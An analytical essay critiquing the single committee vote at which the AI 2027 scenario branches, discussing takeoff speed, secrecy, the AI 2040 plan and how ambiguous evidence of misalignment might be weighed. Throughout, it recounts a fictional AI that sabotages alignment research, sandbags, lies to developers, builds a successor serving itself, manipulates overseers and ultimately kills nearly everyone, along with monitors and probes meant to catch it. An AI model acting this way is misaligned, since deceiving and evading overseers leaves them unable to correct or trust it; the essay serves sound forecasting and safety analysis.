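# Would anyone recognise the moment to slow down? Criticisms of decision points in AGI scenario forecasts

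## The choice to race or slow down, as the scenarios tell it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Most people who forecast its arrival give numbers, such as a median year or an extrapolated trend. A few instead write scenario forecasts, which are dated, detailed stories of how the future might go, offered as predictions or as aids to prediction. These stories appeal because they have to specify details that a probability can leave out, such as who is in the room when a company learns that its best AI system may be working against it, and what those people do next.

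The best known of these stories is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who had written a rougher scenario of the same kind in 2021. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a blogger, turned their material into readable prose. The group publishes as the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. The scenario drew on comments from more than a hundred people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants played companies, governments or AI systems. When it was published, the group thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Its readers outside the field include Vice President JD Vance, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

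*AI 2027* follows a single line of events for most of its length. In October 2027 a committee votes, and the story splits in two, with one version for each result. A branch point is a place like this in a scenario, where the story divides into different endings according to one decision. A juncture is a period in the real world when a choice is open and has large, lasting effects, whether or not anyone notices. The criticisms all concern how well a branch point represents a juncture, and to judge them one needs to know fairly exactly what happens in the story.

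### The story up to the vote

OpenBrain, the fictional company at the centre of AI 2027, leads its American competitors by three to nine months. Its serious rival is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company that has the government's backing and, since February 2027, a stolen copy of an OpenBrain model. OpenBrain uses each AI model to speed up research on the next. AI 2027 tracks the effect with a progress multiplier, the number of times faster AI research advances with AI help than it would without. The multiplier counts improvements in algorithms but not growth in computing power. It is 1.5 in early 2026, 10 by June 2027, and about 50 in September 2027, with a new model called Agent-4.

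OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each a better AI researcher than any human and thinking at roughly fifty times human speed. With them, the company makes a year of algorithmic progress in a week, and its scientists can barely follow the work. OpenBrain has also put Agent-4 in charge of cybersecurity, because it fears another Chinese theft and has nothing else as good at hacking.

Kokotajlo and colleagues tell the reader that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it, but the people in the story have to find this out. Agent-3, the older model that OpenBrain uses as a monitor, finds signs, none conclusive on its own, that Agent-4 is sabotaging research that might expose it. The safety researchers circulate an internal memo. In a series of tense meetings, they ask the company to suspend Agent-4, go back to Agent-3, and have it design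 a successor that people can understand and trust, even if the result is less capable. The leadership is interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is two months behind, and Agent-4 is still at work at the end of September. This already looks like a juncture under the definition above, because the leaders could have stopped and instead let the work continue without settling the matter, but the story does not branch there.

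In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times*. The public, already suspicious of AI, is furious, and Congress sends subpoenas to officials, executives and members of the safety team. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The White House was nervous before the leak because it had spent a year misjudging how fast the technology would move. It now worries that the AI may be out of control, that OpenBrain may be too powerful even if the AI is under control, and that voters are losing their jobs.

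In *AI 2027*, the US government responds by amending its existing contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, a joint body of company leaders and US officials that decides whether to race or slow down. Officials consider replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone they trust, but drop the idea when employees protest. The people who built and deployed Agent-4 therefore help judge whether it is safe.

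In *AI 2027*, two groups then brief the committee. The worried researchers want OpenBrain to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project now depends on a system that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would give up the American lead. In their view, the government could protect that lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, and they consider both extreme and unlikely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets some extra safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

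### Six to four, twice

The committee votes 6–4 "to continue internal use of Agent-4" in the race ending and 6–4 "to slow down and reassess" in the slowdown ending, so two members changing sides would reverse either result. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say which members those would be, or how the votes split between company and government. They attribute the slowdown vote to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment, but both are present before the story divides and in the race ending too, so nothing in the scenario up to that point explains why the committee votes one way rather than the other.

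Both motions are also modest, and nobody on the committee votes to race. In the race ending, the majority gets something very like the chief executive's compromise. OpenBrain announces new safety measures, adjusts the document that sets out how its models should behave, and retrains a little, and the warning signs go away. In the slowdown ending, the majority leaves Agent-4 running but has OpenBrain lock the shared memory through which its copies had been coordinating, so that they must write to one another in English, which weaker models can read. The company has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down only later, when isolated copies contradict each other under questioning. The slowdown is thus two decisions, a cautious one made under doubt and a firmer one made once most of the doubt has gone, and nobody would have gathered the evidence for the second if the first vote had gone the other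 way.

The two votes lead to very different outcomes. In the race ending, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins over the committee and then the government, and by mid-2028 it directs much of the economy and a military build-up against China. In 2029 it joins its equally misaligned Chinese counterpart in a sham peace, under which both countries hand their computing hardware to a shared replacement called Consensus-1. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in outside experts and builds a new line of models, beginning with one that reasons in English its developers can read. The President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives him powers over private industry, to transfer most of the trailing American companies' computing power to OpenBrain. By April 2028 the company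 has a loyal superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans in every domain. This AI also makes a deal with the misaligned Chinese AI, poverty ends, and around 2030 countries begin to join a world government under evident American control. Humans remain in charge, but only a very small group of them controls the AI systems.

Both endings contain later choices with similar stakes. In the race ending, China offers unprecedented concessions in November 2027 in return for a treaty to pause, and the President, at OpenBrain's urging, declines because America is winning. In the slowdown ending, the President is shown a possible compromise with China in February 2028 but chooses to try for outright victory. Two months later, OpenBrain lets its superintelligence continue designing more capable successors while some people beg for more time. The scenario could have branched at any of these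 points, and many other branches were tried during writing. AI 2027 also describes December 2027 as, looking back, probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of keeping control. So even in the race ending, the critical period lasts about two months past the vote, and placing the branch at the vote was an authorial choice.

### A deal between governments

The story also depends on OpenBrain's dominance, since ten people can settle the matter only if one company is far enough ahead. The AI Futures Project later changed that assumption in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), where OpenBrain enters 2027 with two American competitors only a month behind. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the group published in July 2026, departs further from the original story. Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean return as authors, joined by Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt,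 according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Alexander contributed less this time and is not a co-author.

The main choice in *AI 2040* is whether the United States and China will agree to slow down together. In *AI 2027*, human diplomats fail to reach such an agreement in both endings. America refuses the Chinese offer in one, and in the other the two sides debate several options in December 2027 and do nothing. Treaties come later, once AI systems are negotiating. Alexander calls the joint regime the linchpin of the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In his account, a series of alarming episodes in the late 2020s persuades the US government that it is losing control of events, but its analysts keep warning that China will pull ahead if America slows down alone. So the President proposes common rules, and China, which shares some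 of these fears and is also losing the race, accepts.

Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement has to hold even if both try to cheat. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that each side may inspect. The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips. They calculate that a cheat would need more than a decade to train a dangerous system on the remaining 1.5 percent, and the timetable is based partly on that figure. The two governments cap how capable AI systems may be and raise the cap in step. In the mid-2030s they hold it at about the level of the most gifted humans and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, rather than in 2030 as the authors would otherwise have expected.

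This plan spreads the decisions over years instead of leaving them to a single vote in October 2027. Larsen told Axios that it would stretch development over perhaps a decade, whereas the present course might take a single year. The plan still has a critical decision point, however, because everything after the late 2020s depends on one president making the offer and one rival government accepting it.

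*AI 2040* is not evidence that real governments would recognise such a moment either. The AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Alexander explains that America makes only good choices in the scenario because the authors decided it would, while every other country behaves as they think it really would. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change on which the policy depends. He reports that individual authors give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. His objection is about feasibility rather than branch points, but it also applies to them, because the scenario assumes a president wise enough to recognise the moment. The other plans sketched alongside Plan A do not provide this evidence either. In a forum reply to readers of the AI Futures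 Project's announcement, a team member explains that these shorter scenarios trail off without a definite outcome.

Only *AI 2027* is presented as a prediction, so its committee vote is the decision to examine. Four objections apply to it, though few critics have published them this directly. First, the evidence in reality might be so ambiguous that the people in charge would not realise it was time to decide. Second, the people able to slow things down might number far more than ten, spread across rival companies and several governments, with no body in which they all vote. Third, a company might reach the race ending through many small approvals, each reasonable enough, without ever considering the question as a whole. Fourth, the fork may be plain only to someone who already knows both endings, as the authors and their readers do, and not to the committee members.

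## Why the authors expect one concentrated decision

Part of the case for a single vote comes from writing the forecast as a story, which has to be concrete and usually follows the likeliest continuation at each step. The other part is about the world. The authors think secrecy would leave few people informed enough to decide, and speed would leave them very little time. Only secrecy and speed are reasons to expect such a vote in reality, but the story format explains much of how the vote is depicted, and some complaints about the branch point are complaints about storytelling.

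### One path out of many

Kokotajlo and colleagues say they depict one of many possible futures. They call predicting superhuman AI in 2027 an impossible task, like predicting the course of a third world war in that year. They defend the attempt by comparing it with the US military's practice of gaming out a conflict over Taiwan. They argue that describing a whole scenario makes forecasters notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed. It also commits forecasters to claims that other people can check years later.

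The authors give specific detail even where they know least. From the committee's briefing onwards, they are guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. They could have written only that such a system would find some way to win, but they thought that leaving out the detail would lose much of the project's value.

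This is a good defence of specifying a committee, a month and a vote count. The authors never claimed that a real decision would look exactly like this, so a critic who complains that none will is not contradicting them. They explored other branches, profess no particular attachment to this one, and invite readers to write their own scenario from wherever they think the story first goes wrong. But the wish to be concrete cannot by itself explain why there is only one vote, because the scenario could have described forty meetings in six organisations just as concretely, although the story would have been longer and duller.

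The authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they went back to the vote and asked what would most likely lead from there to humans remaining in control. They say that the result is not a recommendation and that they do not endorse many of the choices in either branch, although they do think slowing down is the better choice at the vote. Unlike the race ending, which is a forecast, the slowdown ending describes the most likely route to an outcome the authors had already chosen. Readers can therefore learn little from it about what would probably follow a real vote to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), is generally sympathetic to the group but calls this ending a hail mary pass, in which the authors make things turn out well to show that this is possible.

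### The likeliest path and the probable interruptions

Within weeks of publication, a reader named Yitzi wrote an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest slow the growth of computing power. This delays the intelligence explosion (the run of rapid gains that the authors expect once AI systems do AI research) into the next decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that this could happen. They wrote that if a market crash, a Taiwan war and public unrest each have a 30 percent chance, their scenario leaves out each one because it is unlikely on its own, even though at least one of them will probably occur.

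If the three shocks are independent and each has a 30 percent chance of occurring, the chance that none occurs is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, which leaves about 66 percent for at least one. Of the eight possible combinations, the one without any shock is still by far the most likely. A crash alone has a chance of 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 15 percent, and all three shocks together, as in Yitzi's version, have a chance of less than 3 percent. An author who must pick one combination should therefore pick the one without shocks, and should expect it to be wrong about two times in three.

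The 66 percent figure is probably too high because it assumes the shocks are independent, and a war over Taiwan would very likely bring a market crash. The more often the shocks occur together, the lower the chance of at least one, down to 30 percent if they always coincide. But the authors' list ends in "etc", and a fourth independent shock with the same 30 percent chance would raise the figure to 76 percent.

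The same reasoning explains why the authors' median, the year by which they think AGI is 50% likely to have arrived, is later than their most likely year, 2027. Shocks mostly cause delay, and hardly anything could bring AGI forward by ten years, so their forecast has a long tail of later dates. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen's medians for AI that can do virtually everything humans can were 2028, 2031 and 2031 respectively. By November 2025 they had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement in Asterisk that the three wrote with two prominent critics.

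Those later medians are estimates of when the dangerous period begins, so they don't count against the branch point. The number of chances to decide depends on how long the period lasts, and a three-month period leaves as little time in 2033 as in 2027.

Kokotajlo and colleagues treat the omitted shocks as sources of delay, but a shock could also change who makes the decision and what they think they are deciding. A government at war over Taiwan would be unlikely to set up a joint committee to weigh an internal safety memo on its merits. It might hand the whole project to the military or switch off data centres to save power, and in either case nobody would have voted on whether to race. The scenario without shocks therefore presents a clearer confrontation over Agent-4 than Kokotajlo and colleagues should expect to see.

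### Few people would know

In the scenario, secrecy begins nine months before the vote. In January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team finds that its new model, Agent-2, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection if it ever "wanted" to. The company decides not to release it. From then on, the only people who know what the model can do are the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and the Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years.

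The number of people who know about the newest models hardly grows as the models improve. By May the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, but most politicians, officials and journalists still underestimate the pace, partly because insiders' accounts sound like science fiction. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment, so the British government is not told about models used only inside the company. Because of a new rule on security clearances, some employees who sympathise with AI safety are sidelined or dismissed for fear that they might leak. In July OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker model, to the public, which first hears of Agent-4 in October.

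People who do not know a decision is open cannot take part in it, and they put little pressure on those who can. Kokotajlo and colleagues stood by a forecast that only 4 percent of people would name AI as the most important problem in Gallup's poll in 2027, partly because they expected the most frightening capabilities to stay secret. In the scenario, the share of Americans naming AI reaches 20 percent in October, after the leak.

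Anton Leicht, one of the critics they answered, thinks this kind of secrecy is too expensive to keep up. AI companies need ever larger sums for chips, staff and energy, and he thinks investors and governments will keep providing them only if they see products in successful use. The authors replied that the intelligence explosion should take about a year, and that private demonstrations could keep the money coming for that long. They pointed to Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $30 billion before it had made any product. They added that companies would need only more freedom to choose what to release, not complete secrecy.

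The example is weaker than it looks, because the scenario puts OpenBrain's capital expenditure at $200 billion by 2026, several times the value of that company. The argument from secrecy also depends on the argument from speed. The reply is still reasonable if the explosion takes one year, but it would be much weaker if the explosion took five, since few investors would pay for that long on the strength of demonstrations.

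The Oversight Committee is created because the secret is out, so other people's ignorance can no longer explain why only ten people decide. Everyone else is excluded partly because the contract gives seats only to the company and the executive branch, and partly because a legislature could hardly pass a law in the few weeks that remain.

At that stage, keeping secrets from the AI system may matter more than keeping them from the public. A reader, Wei Dai, asked why Agent-4, which runs the company's cybersecurity and could read the discussions about itself, lets the committee lock its shared memory without fighting back. Kokotajlo called this a good objection and offered several possible answers. Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, or it might think an escape too risky. The committee might also decide in secret and act before Agent-4 found out. That last possibility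 favours a small committee that acts all at once, and it is perhaps the strongest practical reason in the exchange for expecting a concentrated decision. However, Kokotajlo could only hope that the members would be clever enough to do this.

### Three meetings or sixty

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and forecasters call it fast if it takes about a year or less. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain's progress multiplier is 10 in June 2027, 25 in August and about 50 in September. A multiplier of 10 means the company makes ten months of ordinary algorithmic progress between monthly meetings. At 25 it makes about two years' worth, and at 50 more than four.

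These figures overstate overall progress because the multiplier leaves out growth in computing power, which normally accounts for about half of the gains and continues at its usual rate. The authors therefore convert June's multiplier of 10 to about 5 overall. The same calculation reduces September's 50 to about 25, so a committee that met monthly would still face about two years of progress, at the normal pace, between meetings.

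In the race ending, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027 and an AI better than any human at all AI research in August. Agent-4 takes over the research in September. An AI vastly better than the best researcher follows in November, and superintelligence in December. That leaves three months between Agent-4, the system that worries the committee, and one that no committee could hope to supervise. A committee meeting monthly could meet about three times in that period, compared with sixty times if the same progress took five years.

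A committee that met sixty times could make many mistakes and still have time to correct them. It could tighten a rule, see what happened and loosen it months later, ask outsiders to run tests and wait for the results, and replace members who did the job badly, so no single vote would decide very much. With three meetings, the committee has only the second and third in which to correct a mistake made at the first. In the race ending it cannot do so, because by then Agent-4 has built a successor that is winning the members over.

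Speed alone would leave the committee with about three decisions, so something else has to reduce them to one. In the scenario, a majority that lets Agent-4 keep working also lets it shape the evidence that later meetings would need. The case for a single decision therefore depends on deception and influence as much as on pace. In a fast takeoff with an AI that could not hide its goals, the committee would have two more chances.

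The authors are not very confident about the pace. In their scenario, AI systems go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks during 2027. They call this roughly their median guess and think it plausible that the change would happen up to about five times slower or faster. Applied evenly, that range means the three months after Agent-4 could last anywhere from eighteen days to fifteen months. A monthly committee might not meet at all in eighteen days, but over fifteen months it would meet fifteen times, and the October vote would look much more like the start of a long debate.

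### Whether research would speed up so much

The authors forecast takeoff by estimating how long each step would take if only humans worked on the software, then shortening that time according to how much they expect AI to help. One critic, Steve Newman, noted how heavily the forecast depends on the expected help from AI. As Kokotajlo and colleagues summarise him, they give about a hundred years for humans alone to reach full superintelligence and about one year with AI, which he calculates requires a 250-fold speed-up.

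Newman's objection uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *f* of a job stays at its old pace, the whole job can never run more than 1/*f* times as fast as before, however quick everything else becomes. If one percent of the work stays at human speed, the maximum speed-up is 100-fold. A 250-fold speed-up requires that no more than 0.4 percent stay at human speed. Newman thinks AI research is bound to contain at least one such bottleneck.

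The authors endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, later one of their co-authors. Greenblatt argues that a superhuman AI researcher is, by definition, better than the best humans at every part of the research, so human work would no longer hold it back. He concedes that limited computing power for experiments still could, but he thinks a better researcher gets far more out of the same experiments. If the best employee of an AI company uses computing power ten times as well as the median one, an AI ahead of the best employee by two such tenfold gaps would use it a hundred times as well as that employee.

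Greenblatt answers the objection about the human bottleneck by assuming that the superhuman researcher exists, which is fair because the scenario assumes it too. His answer on computing power extends a pattern well beyond the range in which anyone has observed it, and he himself asks whether skill in choosing experiments could go that high. The scenario partly accounts for this limit. Adjusted for speed, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-4 do the raw thinking of fifteen million people, but the company gets only a fiftyfold gain in algorithmic progress because experiments are scarce. Whether fifty is low enough is an empirical question that this argument cannot settle.

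The best-known argument for a slow transition is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, the same month *AI 2027* appeared. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Electricity took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. Developers also have to learn slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, reached a superhuman level in a few hours. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades of a similar learning process, because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing.

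Most of this concerns what happens outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from its deployment, and they say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. In *AI 2027* the danger grows inside one company's data centres, where Agent-4 doesn't need customers or redesigned factories. The two sides disagree about where the danger lies at least as much as about how fast it is approaching, so proof that hospitals and law firms will adopt AI slowly would not change the scenario's October vote.

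Narayanan and Kapoor are more tentative about the pace of research itself. They mention that AI researchers have always crowded around popular ideas, that hardware has often held the field back, and that new ideas find it harder to break through in fields that publish more papers. They grant that AI systems might one day improve AI methods without limit, but they think automation in AI development is more likely to keep growing gradually than to reach "a singular, discontinuous moment". They are arguing about technology and do not raise the objection to branch points, but their view implies it, because gradual automation would not make any particular October stand out as the time to vote.

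AI Futures Project answered in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI would probably enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems would make the gradualists' calculations about what AI cannot do irrelevant. The joint statement in Asterisk narrowed the dispute considerably. Both camps accept that, before AI can match top humans at virtually everything, automating one part of research will leave another part as the bottleneck, so progress will speed up without exploding. Both also describe progress as continuous. They disagree about what happens once AI systems can do all of AI research. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect a dramatic acceleration. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will still need feedback from the real world, at the real world's pace, but they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems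 do achieve self-improvement.

Larsen and Kapoor spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and to their surprise the group found none. This complicates the question of a single decision. If the two camps expect much the same events until AI automates research, an official cannot use those events to tell which camp is right, and by the time the forecasts diverge, the fast scenario has only months left to run.

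The argument resumed in July 2026, when *AI 2040* was published. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Richard Ngo had helped to criticise and improve the plan while the group was writing it, but he remained unpersuaded by its view of takeoff. Ngo argues that measured capabilities have risen extremely fast, but that apart from AI companies' revenue, their effects on the world have been underwhelming. People ten or twenty years ago, if shown today's test scores, would probably have imagined a world that AI had already transformed. He therefore thinks anyone who predicts a sudden vertical rise should explain why test scores and real-world effects will not diverge in the same way over the next decade. He expects the AI industry to gain power gradually, until in ten to twenty years control over AI matters about as much as control over the American or Chinese military does now.

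Kokotajlo agreed with some of Ngo's other criticisms but rejected the charge that the group had accepted a sharp takeoff uncritically. He replied that he has published dated predictions since 2021 and that they have erred in both directions. He overestimated AI persuasion, but AI companies' revenue and AI's contribution to economic growth have both exceeded *AI 2027*'s predictions. He also asked why AI companies' internal use of AI to speed up AI research should not count as an effect on the world. He thinks it is probably the most important effect and is arriving sooner than almost everyone expected, perhaps including him.

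Kokotajlo seems to have the stronger argument on this last point, because the branch point depends on what happens inside a company and Ngo's divergence shows up mostly outside. But one of Ngo's tentative explanations also applies inside a company. He notes that whole fields of clever, hard-working people have made little progress, such as psychology, where decades of research ended in a crisis over results that nobody could reproduce. It may be hard to get many contributions to accumulate, and 300,000 copies of Agent-4 would face the same difficulty. The scenario assumes that they cooperate extremely well.

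The authors' own corrections point towards delay, at least on the way to a superhuman coder. In July 2025 they reported that updates to their model had pushed its median date for that milestone back by a year and a half, and in December they replaced a published curve that they had generated wrongly. Neither correction shows how quickly AI would advance after that milestone. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) regard the degree to which AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator of rapid gains. They suggest that planners drop their slower assumptions once AI has substantially automated more than half of that research. They add that the companies are best placed to measure this but have competitive reasons to keep the figures to themselves, and that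 outsiders who try to infer it from indirect signs will do much worse. If the companies do keep the figures secret, governments will lack the best evidence of how much time they have.

### How smooth progress can produce a threshold

Progress can be continuous and still include a decisive moment, so the joint statement does not establish the gradualists' case. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with a nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron that splits a uranium atom releases further neutrons, which may split further atoms. The course of the reaction depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Adding a little uranium raises the factor smoothly, and nothing about the individual collisions changes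 when the factor passes one.

A small change in *k*, the factor by which the number of neutrons multiplies each generation, can lead to a very different outcome. After *n* generations, the original number is multiplied by *k* to the power *n*. After a thousand generations, a million neutrons become about 43 if *k* is 0.99, and about 21 billion if *k* is 1.01.

AI research would have a threshold of the same kind if each improvement in AI helped to produce the next. If each round of improvement led to a slightly smaller one, the gains would die away, and AI would remain a useful tool for researchers who set the pace themselves. If each round led to a slightly larger one, the gains would build on one another. Newman's bottlenecks, Greenblatt's better experiments and Ngo's failures to accumulate are all reasons for a lower or higher estimate of the ratio between each round's gains and the previous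 round's. The two camps could agree on every measurement up to the threshold and still disagree about whether AI will cross it.

The analogy with a runaway reaction is limited because research would eventually run out of discoveries. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a training cost that human researchers halve once a year. At 100 times the speed, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before levelling off. Five to ten years of research would still take only 18 to 37 days, too fast for a committee that meets monthly to keep up.

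Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement holds that superintelligence would be just as deadly if it arrived slowly. It treats thresholds as a reason to act early, because nobody knows where they are. The human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan, but no one looking at the smaller brain could have said how much more growth would lead to science and industry. The case for a single vote requires both a threshold and people who can tell that they are near it, and over any one generation a factor of 0.99 and a factor of 1.01 look almost exactly alike.

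## Would the evidence be clear enough to act on?

Officials who want to slow down in time have to judge both how dangerous the current AI system is and how soon the next one will arrive. In *AI 2027* they have little evidence to work with. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that there is "no smoking gun" against Agent-4. The objection is that real warning signs would be at least this ambiguous, so nobody would treat them as a reason to stop and decide.

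### The case against Agent-4

In one experiment, Agent-3 adds random noise to copies of Agent-4. Noise should make an AI system worse at its work, but the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been devoting part of its ability to secretly doing them badly. OpenBrain also has probes, tools trained on many examples of bad behaviour to detect similar patterns in an AI's internal activity. The probes keep indicating that copies of Agent-4 are thinking about deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke an AI into misbehaving, produces further warning signs.

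Each result could have an innocent explanation. Some prompts work better than others for no reason anyone can find, and the same might be true of some disturbances. The probes give false positives, and for all OpenBrain knows, every alarm is false. With 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running, a probe that wrongly flagged one copy in a thousand each day would give the safety team 300 false alarms to look into.

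The researchers also have evidence from model organisms, which are AI systems they deliberately make misaligned to study them. These experiments suggest that a misaligned system would stay misaligned throughout OpenBrain's training and that the company would be unable to tell. Agent-4's good test results are therefore weak evidence that it is aligned, since a misaligned system could have achieved them too, though the experiments don't show that Agent-4 is misaligned.

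The worried researchers argue that OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect or remove scheming, and that both the red-teaming and the probes suggest it may be happening. Their colleagues answer that red-teaming and probes are prone to false alarms, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could surely do little harm while Agent-3 monitors it in a secure data centre. Someone convinced by the point about monitoring could accept everything in the memo and still vote to carry on.

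AI 2027's own short summary calls the evidence "speculative but frightening". It adds that the company and defence officials who make the decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down, which gives them a motive to prefer the innocent explanations. In the summary, researchers "discover" that the AI has been lying to them about work that could expose it, but in the full story they only suspect this before the vote.

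Although the evidence is ambiguous, the committee has a clear occasion to judge it, with a briefing from each side and a motion to vote on. Earlier in the story, people with similar doubts have no such occasion. In April 2027 the safety team's tests of Agent-3 are inconclusive. The model is caught lying less often as its honesty training goes on, but nobody can tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. OpenBrain generally places the burden of proof on the doubters, and work continues. Work also continues in September, after the tense meetings about Agent-4. The evidence is no better in October, but by then it has leaked to a newspaper. The vote is therefore plausible only to the extent that such a leak is plausible.

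### Seventy-five percent or 36 percent

Reasonable people could split over evidence like this. Suppose, for example, that all the committee members initially put the chance that Agent-4 is misaligned at 10 percent (odds of 1:9). They then learn of three signs, the noise result, the probe alarms and the red-teaming, each three times as likely to appear if Agent-4 is misaligned as if it is not. If the signs are independent, the members can apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, by multiplying the odds by three for each sign. This raises the odds from 1:9 to 27:9, a 75 percent probability of misalignment.

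But the signs might share an innocent cause. Agent-4 does alignment research, so even a harmless version might spend much of its time thinking about deception, which could both set off the probes and affect its answers to the red team. Someone who had seen one sign would then learn less from the next. If the three signs together are only five times as likely when Agent-4 is misaligned as when it is not, the odds of misalignment are 5 to 9, or a probability of about 36 percent.

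If the committee has agreed to slow down above 50 percent, the members who think the signs are independent will vote to slow down, and those who suspect a common cause will vote to continue. Both groups agree on the starting probability, the signs and how strong each sign is as evidence on its own. To settle whether the signs are independent, they would need to know how often the signs appear together in harmless systems as capable as Agent-4, but they have no system that capable that they know to be harmless. The model organisms can't provide this information because they are misaligned by design.

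These numbers are only illustrative, and the starting probability matters as much as the common cause. Three independent signs raise a starting probability of 3 percent to only about 46 percent, while even the weaker evidence, which multiplies the odds by five, raises a starting probability of 20 percent to about 56 percent.

A threshold of 50 percent is also a strange choice for a decision with these stakes. Let *C* be the loss from slowing down unnecessarily, and *L* the extra loss from carrying on when the AI is misaligned. A committee that wants to minimise its expected losses should slow down once the probability of misalignment exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*). This equals 50 percent only if the two mistakes are equally bad. If carrying on with a misaligned AI is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10 percent, which is the probability the members assigned before they saw any evidence.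 They would then not need to argue about common causes, because 36 and 75 percent are both far above the threshold.

Doubtful evidence can therefore be enough to act on. The argument about common causes matters only to members whose thresholds lie between 36 and 75 percent, but someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as an AI takeover could easily have a threshold in that range. OpenBrain never openly sets a threshold, but it in effect chooses a high one by putting the burden of proof on the doubters.

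### Smoke without an alarm

Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) makes the best-known argument that the signs will stay doubtful. It answers people who wanted to wait for some indication that AGI was near before working on its safety. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. A student alone responded 75 percent of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care did so only 10 percent of the time. The usual explanation is that people try to look calm while they check whether anyone else is worried, so everyone sees only calm faces.

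Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. People still leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for getting up. He expects there to be evidence that AGI is near but no equivalent of the alarm, because the evidence "is always going to be arguable".

Yudkowsky's view has some historical support, since even the people closest to an invention have misjudged how near it was. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped build the first aeroplane. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. It can also be unclear whether an impressive feat by a machine means that AI has advanced or that the task was easier than people thought. When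 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess by methods that were of little use for anything else. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, used more general methods, but he didn't claim to know whether this meant AGI was less than ten years away.

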